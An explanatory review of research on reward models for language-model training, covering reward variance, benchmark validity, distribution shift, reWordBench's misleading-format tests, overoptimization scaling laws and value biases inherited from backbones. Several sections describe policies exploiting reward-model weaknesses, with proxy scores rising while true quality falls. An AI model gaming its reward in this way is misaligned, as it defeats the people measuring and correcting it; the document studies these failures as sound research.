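$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

An answer therefore gains only if it scores above average, and it gains more if the policy already writes it often. When every likely answer scores close to $\bar r$, all of these changes are tiny. The speed at which the average score rises is the sum of their squares, and since no probability exceeds 1,

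$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y) \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the scores over the policy's answers, which Razin and colleagues call the reward variance. It limits how fast training can raise the score. When it is low, the policy hardly changes, so true quality can't rise quickly either.

This covers only the start of training, which could speed up later. The harder part of the proof shows that it doesn't, because low variance also keeps the rate of change from growing quickly. For real language models, the minimum time to reach a given improvement scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer.

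In a hypothetical example, a policy writes an excellent, decent or poor answer to a prompt, each a third of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers from 0 to 1.

| | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decent answer | 2 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Poor answer | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
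| Pairwise accuracy | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance over the policy's answers | | 0.0003 | 0.087 |
| Chance of the excellent answer after one step | | 34.0% | 47.5% |
| Average true quality after one step | | 2.01 | 2.19 |

Model A ranks every pair correctly, while model B ranks the poor answer above the decent one. But after one training step of the same size, average true quality, which starts at 2, rises by 0.013 with model A and by 0.187 with model B, 14 times as much. Model A uses almost its whole scale to separate sensible answers from gibberish, a distinction this policy doesn't need to learn. Model A would still be the better choice for best-of-N sampling, because it would never pick a poor answer over a decent one.

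Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, and treated ArmoRM's scores as true human preference. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by reducing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate by definition. They put all the reward models' scores on a common scale.

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These results come from only six models, and according to the paper, the negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model, which is artificial.

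Training with ArmoRM at first raised true reward more slowly than training with some of its imitators, even though true reward was defined as ArmoRM's own score. The variance of ArmoRM's scores was 0.256, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. With the imitators, however, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so a wide spread of scores mainly helps in short training runs.

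High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the model ranks answers wrongly. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised the scores it assigned fastest but did not produce the best policies. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy, as the theory predicts, because a reward model's scores can vary more across one policy's answers than across another's.

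This could explain the Llama-based reward models that ranked Tulu's answers well but trained the policy badly. Malik and colleagues cite the theory but don't report how much each reward model's scores varied on Tulu's answers. Measuring this would take little compute, since the policy would generate answers only once and no model would need training.

### Letting people vote on the trained policies

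All of these experiments measured success with automated tests or another reward model. In 2024, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had people on Chatbot Arena vote on the resulting models.

The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team labeled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and another answer, from a randomly drawn place in the model's ranking, as rejected. The team trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

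| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The first four reward models clearly improved the policy, but any effect of the other five was too small to detect from the votes. Even the largest gain, 38 points, means people would prefer the new policy to the original only about 55% of the time.

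Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena results. The two Skywork models and NVIDIA's 340B model had all scored 92 or more on RewardBench, but the policies trained with them finished below the untrained policy. Accuracy on Frick and colleagues' own set of human votes predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness.

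With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared a dozen measures across a dozen domains, so the best result will look somewhat better than it is. The benchmark also closely resembles the outcome it is meant to predict, since both consist of Arena votes. Four team members had worked on the Athene models, but the voting was blind.

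In DPO, the reward model only labels a fixed set of answers from the original policy, whereas in PPO it scores new answers as the policy changes. Only the ranking matters in DPO, so the spread of the scores and a difference in tokenizer should have little effect. Skywork's 8B model has the same backbone as the policy, but that didn't give it an advantage. InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, trained a better policy.

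### Later tests

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) is the closest repeat of the PPO experiment. It also used 17 reward models and Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy, and it trained the policies on multilingual prompts with GRPO. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results. Scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

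Papers that introduce new benchmarks often report that the benchmark predicts downstream results better than others do. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. Such findings are believable, but the people who design a benchmark usually also choose the outcome it has to predict. The findings are stronger evidence for testing a reward model on material close to its intended use than for any one benchmark.

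Benchmark scores can also fail to predict results for generative reward models. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same Qwen3-8B policy in separate runs. The reward models scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including pairs from RewardBench 2. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

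Lai and colleagues trace this to reward models reaching correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply for its bullet points instead of its empathy. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the reward models they tested, plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' results. Counting a verdict only when its reasons also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

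The low figures for plain accuracy depend heavily on the one collapse, which accuracy failed to predict. Accuracy was a fair guide for the other six reward models, correlating at 0.65 to 0.81 with the policies' results, depending on the benchmark. The stricter measure relies on Google's Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference explanations and to decide whether the reasons match.

The broadest test is in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by several of the researchers behind the reward variance theory. They trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and again used ArmoRM as the standard of quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was sometimes negative. The pattern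 was similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT model judged the policies instead of ArmoRM.

Their explanation is that some scoring errors do no harm and a few help. Suppose the best possible answer should score 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. The policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The formula for a training step then reinforces the mediocre answer 89 times as strongly as the best one, because the mediocre answer is more common. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate but would lead the policy directly to the best one.

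Shang and colleagues saw something similar in a real model that had to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each rule could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could lead it to learn both.

They also propose a corrected accuracy measure that doesn't count an error if every rejected answer still scores below the average for the policy's answers, since training won't make such rejected answers more likely. Computing it requires sample answers from the policy, so a reward model gets a different score for each policy. The corrected measure usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

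## How accuracy changes with new prompts, new answers and new raters

A reward model learns from one collection of prompts, answers and judgements, and developers then use it on others. This difference, called distribution shift, usually lowers accuracy. Its four kinds often occur together.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompts | A model trained on English prompts scores answers to Spanish ones |
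| The source or style of the answers | A model trained on one language model's long, formatted answers scores another's short, plain ones |
| The raters' standards | A model trained on the choices of people who like brief answers serves users who want detail |
| The policy | Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward high-scoring answers unlike any in the training pairs |

Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models for reasoning describes an experiment in which Levine and colleagues changed the prompts and the answers separately. The reward model got 72.3% of familiar pairs right. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered this to 70.3%, while replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. Random words are a crude imitation of a different writing style, so this doesn't show that new answers generally lower accuracy more than new prompts do.

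### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, changed the whole dataset and kept only the broad goal. They used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on all three with the same goal. The paper is mainly about reward models that learn from a smaller model's labels, but for comparison the team also trained some on the datasets' true labels. These are the accuracies of the true-label models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the backbone:

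| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
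| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Models are best compared within a column, where the test pairs are the same. The HelpSteer3 model scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test set, partly because Anthropic Helpful is a harder test. Even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% on it. The HelpSteer3 model scores nearly 12 points below that, and this is the part of the drop that comes from training on a different dataset.

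Le and colleagues ran the same tests with Qwen3-8B. Across both backbones, models trained on a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower on average than models trained on the test's own dataset. The average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness, with a drop in all twelve comparisons. It was only 2.0 points for harmlessness, because on PKU-SafeRLHF the models trained on other datasets did better than the one trained on it. With the Llama backbone, the model trained on RAIL beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, even though RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets. Perhaps the PKU-SafeRLHF training labels are noisier than its test labels.

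The study can't show which kind of shift reduced accuracy, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair on a scale, Anthropic's raters picked the better answer, and GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Having HelpSteer3's raters relabel Anthropic's pairs could isolate the effect of the raters. If the HelpSteer3 model then did well on those pairs, the raters' different standards would explain most of its drop in accuracy.

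#### Keeping the internal states close to the original

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages general features that the backbone learned in pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty to the loss for each answer:

$$\frac{\lambda}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the reward model's final internal state at token $t$ of the answer, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding state in a frozen copy of the original backbone, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $m$ is the length of the state. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

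The team tested anchoring only on reward models trained on a smaller model's labels, which was meant to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On unfamiliar datasets, these models scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset's true labels. Anchoring reduced the gap to 5.5 points, close to the 5.2-point gap for models trained on the true labels of a different dataset. So anchoring removed most of the loss caused by poor labels, but not the loss caused by switching datasets.

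Results for individual pairs of datasets varied widely. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. With the same two datasets, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%. The weakest of the three penalties worked best, so an even weaker one might do better. It is also unknown whether anchoring would help a developer who already has good labels.

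### Changing only the wording

A narrower test keeps the pairs and changes only their wording or format. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs, none of which should affect which answer is better. Some imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and text translated into Spanish and back. Others are meant to mislead the reward model, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a faulty one.

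The team tested seven scoring models and three generative ones, all near the top of RewardBench, and found large drops in accuracy in both groups. Some of the traps pushed accuracy below chance, but ordinary noise also lowered it substantially. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

The clearest example is RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where every correct solution puts its result in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping these formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which means its ranking of more than a fifth of the pairs had depended on the format.

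Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's ratings with a penalty for scoring an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, and $\alpha$ was 10.

| Category | Ordinary training: original pairs | Ordinary training: changed pairs | With penalty: original pairs | With penalty: changed pairs |
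|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

In Chat Hard, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the changed pairs from 16.6 points to 8.7, which the paper describes as roughly half. But more than half of this improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the changed pairs rose by 3.6 points. In Safety, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and the changed pairs. Still, training on paraphrases alone also helped against typos, traps and other changes.

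The penalty also improved best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuning on the selected answers. An AI judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, preferred results from the new reward model to those from the ordinary one up to 59% of the time. The same judge had written the paraphrases, so people might not show the same preference.

Paraphrasing may do little harm to accuracy when the two answers differ clearly in content. *Personalized RewardBench*, whose pairs differ in which of a user's wishes they address, used a language model to reword all its answers, and the accuracy of six open reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. However, for two of the models, the accuracies reported for this test before rewording differ from the paper's main results by more than 6 points, so the figures warrant some caution.

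### Users who want different things

Personalized RewardBench mainly tests reward models on the preferences of individual users. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human annotators gave the first kind average scores of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5.

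The annotators also rated correctness, relevance and helpfulness. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged at least 4.3, but the rejected ones scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, so the two groups are not quite equal in general quality.

The reward models received the question and the answers but nothing about the user. They could therefore identify the user's preferred answer only when the user's wishes matched what people generally prefer, or when the small difference in general quality revealed it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.5% across the benchmark's three subject areas, and the older InternLM2-7B averaged 70.9%. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% without the user's list and between 98% and 99% with it, which suggests that the main obstacle is missing information about the user.

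Adding the user's earlier posts to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those posts into a list of the user's likely wishes brought accuracy back to its original level and often above it.

Another approach is to show the reward model some of a new rater's past choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can't always learn the rater's preferences this way, even from unlimited examples. It can if it is also given the time the rater took over each choice, which carries information about how strong the preference is. The impossibility result depends on the simplified network, since ordinary logistic regression could recover preferences of the same form from enough choices alone. The proof therefore doesn't rule out success with a larger reward model.

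#### Does accuracy on personal preferences predict results in use?

Personalized RewardBench also used six reward models to select answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, or to train it. An AI judge then graded how well the answers met each user's list. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 22.6 | 33.3 |
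| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 21.9 | 32.9 |
| None (the original policy) | | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both figures are higher than those for two older personalized benchmarks, but with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Much of the mismatch comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which was by far the least accurate model but produced the second-best results in both tests. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90, although five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

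PPO also made the policy worse in two of the six runs. The Skywork 8B model averaged 14.2, but its score was 36.1 on questions about lifestyle and only 2.2 on questions about society. The team ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, so overoptimization is a likely cause.

### How overoptimization grows with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as optimization raises a reward model's score. Collecting human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against each small model and tracked the large model's score, called the gold score.

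They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. With the original policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

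For best-of-N sampling, the distance follows from N alone. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the probability density is $N u^{N-1}$, because the other N−1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under this density:

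$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 16 answers, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.835, so $d$ is 1.355. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.3 for $\beta$, the gain in gold score is 1.355 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.355), or 0.80.

| N | KL | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
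| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, which here means about 43 answers, and most of it is already present at 16. Distance grows so slowly with N that undoing the gain takes a huge number of answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they checked it with up to 60,000.

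Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so the same distance reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and allowed more optimization before quality fell. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their quality peaked at about the same distance.

Random errors in the scores would slow the rise in quality, but under simple assumptions they would never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training pairs, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping.

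#### What later work found

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

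In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with an open reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold standard. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled with its preferences. They then tested best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached.

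This peak rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Because $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, the exact formula is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish quickly. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter.

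The same pattern held, with a looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. It also held for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights existing answers instead of training the policy. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or actual policy training. They increased the data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't show how much extra labels for the same prompts would help.

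The decline also appears in real training runs, such as those of Razin and colleagues with imitations of ArmoRM.

### What reduces overoptimization

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that an answer can't exploit all of them at once. Liu and colleagues conclude that this reduces overoptimization without eliminating it, but they don't say by how much. The two-model combination of Zhang, Liu and colleagues helped in PPO but not in best-of-N sampling. An ensemble also helps less when its members make the same mistakes, which is a risk with open reward models because many share backbones or training data.

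Limiting how far the policy moves can stop training before quality falls, but it may not raise the highest quality reached. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the distance the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The reward model's own score keeps rising after quality starts to fall, so developers need human labels or another independent measure of quality to decide when to stop. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so even a much larger dataset justifies only a slightly looser limit.

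Fresh labels address the shift more directly. The developer trains the policy for a while, collects new preferences on its current answers, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds would add

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final gold score. If $\beta$ were 0.3 and $d$ were 3, four rounds would add 1.25, on a scale where gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. But they derived this and didn't test it. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and it must break down when the rounds become very short.

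The closest measured evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who found that PPO scored 2.3 points higher with Tulu's preference pairs than with Skywork's. Tulu's pairs included answers from the starting policy. But no one relabelled the answers as the policy changed, so the experiment shows at most that it helps to start with data that matches the policy.

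## Biases in what open reward models prefer

A policy in training will exploit anything its reward model scores too highly, so it helps to find such preferences before training starts. Benchmarks can miss them because they compare only the answers that their makers chose. A group based mainly at the University of Oxford instead used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to a few simple questions, and found that models with different backbones tend to favour different values. A better-known problem is that many reward models score answers higher for length and formatting, whether or not the content deserves it.

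### Every token as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward model's score for every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. Models with a Llama 3 backbone have about 128,000 tokens and those with a Gemma 2 backbone about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. This method ranks all possible single-token answers without sampling.

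The team tested ten open models with high RewardBench scores, including ArmoRM, three first-version Skywork models and two of Dorka's. Rankings differed even between models from the same developer. One developer's 2B Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also scored "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" highly. Its 3B Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom", with high scores for "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

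To compare the models with people, the team used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data consisted of 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 items from Wikipedia. The team used each reward model to score the items as answers to a similar question, then measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, which means their rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs, and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but ArmoRM ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first and another model ranked "Sports bra" first.

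The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, so a reward model whose scores differ from their preferences isn't necessarily wrong. Differences between the reward models' scores are harder to discount, since the models all scored the same text.

### Question framing and identity groups

The reward models also scored tokens as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. The second ranking was therefore not the reverse of the first, which it would have been if the models treated "worst" as the opposite of "best".

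The question's wording also affected which words the models distinguished most sharply. When it asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated negative words from one another. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models reversed individually. Christian and colleagues worry that asking raters for the better answer, and never the worse one, leaves reward models insensitive to differences between harmful answers. This concern is speculative. When raters compare only two answers, choosing the better one also identifies the worse one, so the wording matters only if it changes their choice.

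More common words also tended to score higher. After the team allowed for how positive each word was, this effect remained significant in eight models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best".

The most troubling results are the low scores for the names of some groups of people. In the 3B Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token. "Black people" ranked around 200th among EloEverything's users but around 6,600th on average among the reward models. The team suspects this is a side effect of safety training. Raters reject hateful answers that name these groups, so a reward model may learn to penalize the names themselves.

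That explanation also fits the results of a search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens. In the one model the team searched, "Jews" turned up for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the model had learned a negative association with the group, it should have given that answer a high score on the "worst" question. Low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group. A policy trained on such scores might avoid naming these groups even in a history lesson, but the team didn't train one to test this.

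### Values that come from the backbone

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. The answers came from word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

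On positive questions, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, both differences reversed, as expected if the models treat agency and communion as good. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. For two normal distributions that far apart, a random draw from the higher one would exceed a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

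The Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ in degree. The Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they still favoured communion at the very top. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words. The results for moral values such as authority, loyalty and sanctity were less clear, because the differences between the two groups did not reverse on negative questions. These models may score such words higher in general.

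Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so size could also explain the gap. The team therefore looked at the backbones and found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words as the next token. The split was already present after pretraining, before any chat training.

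The team also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Working backwards from PPO's ideal solution gives the reward that would turn one model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Tokens that neither model would ever write can have the most extreme ratios, so the team weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability:

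$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. A token that goes from 10% to 40% has a weighted score of 0.25 × 1.39, or 0.35. One that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a Markdown symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the original result.

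### How much preference data weakens the bias

The strongest evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who trained reward models from two backbones, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, more data reduced the gap. The team estimates that counteracting it takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

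That number probably won't hold for every backbone. A model trained from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the others at the largest data size. Two public reward models showed a large gap even after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text, which may preserve its preferences too.

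The team's own runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. Training the whole backbone might weaken the bias with fewer pairs. Choosing pairs that express a particular balance of values might also help, since nobody had selected the pairs in these runs for that purpose.

### From one word to a full answer

"Love" is no more correct than "freedom", so a benchmark of right and wrong answers can't detect a reward model's preference for one over the other. One-word answers are good for finding such preferences, because researchers can test all of them and nothing else in the answer affects the score. These tests are much less informative about how large the effect is in practice.

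Reward models learn from full answers, often hundreds of tokens long, so a one-token answer is very different from their training data. In a full answer, accuracy, relevance and tone also affect the score and could easily outweigh a preference for certain words. The 2025 study also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower one model's score. The highest-scoring strings mixed love, praise and remarks that the question is subjective, much like the one-word results. But they were ungrammatical, and no ordinary policy would write them at the start of training.

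A better test would use reward models with different backbones to score matched pairs of natural answers. For example, two pieces of career advice could have the same facts and length, but one would stress independence and the other family ties. Training a policy with each reward model would then show whether the preference carries over to the policy. Neither study did this, so the claim that policies inherit these values is plausible but untested.

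### How a mild preference for length grows

Length bias starts in the preference pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier measurements in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

If raters prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs and a reward model can tell answers apart only by length, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning. This requires scoring the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The model then ranks the longer answer first in every pair, including the 40% in which raters preferred the shorter one.

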